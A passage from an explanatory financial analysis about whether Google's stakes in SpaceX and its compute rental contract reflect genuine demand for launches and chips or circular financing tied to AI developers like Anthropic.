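Investors probably didn't value the contract anywhere near that highly. They were mostly paying for growth they expected in rockets, Starlink and AI, whereas the contract was a rental agreement that either side could end within a year. SpaceX's shares were not yet trading when the companies signed, so there is no price movement to measure. A launch contract could have the same effect, but the sums would be far smaller.

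The usual reply is that the customers need what they are buying. Google Cloud was short of computers. SpaceX says a 100-megawatt data center usually takes about two years to build from scratch, whereas it had the first part of Colossus II running in 91 days. Google could not have built that capacity itself in time. The demand for launches is also real, since the shortfall Quilty forecasts comes from many satellite companies that have nothing to do with Google's stake.

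This reply is convincing for launches but only partly so for chips. Some of the demand for Google's computers comes from Anthropic, which Google is helping to finance. If investors stopped funding AI developers, all three companies could lose revenue, and Alphabet's shareholdings would probably lose value at the same time. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, considers the stakes "real value" but told MarketWatch that once the companies are public, changes in their share prices could obscure how Google's own business is doing.

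The compute contract will be a better test in 2027, when Google can leave at short notice. If Google stays after its own data centers can meet its need for chips, that need will be a weaker explanation for the contract.
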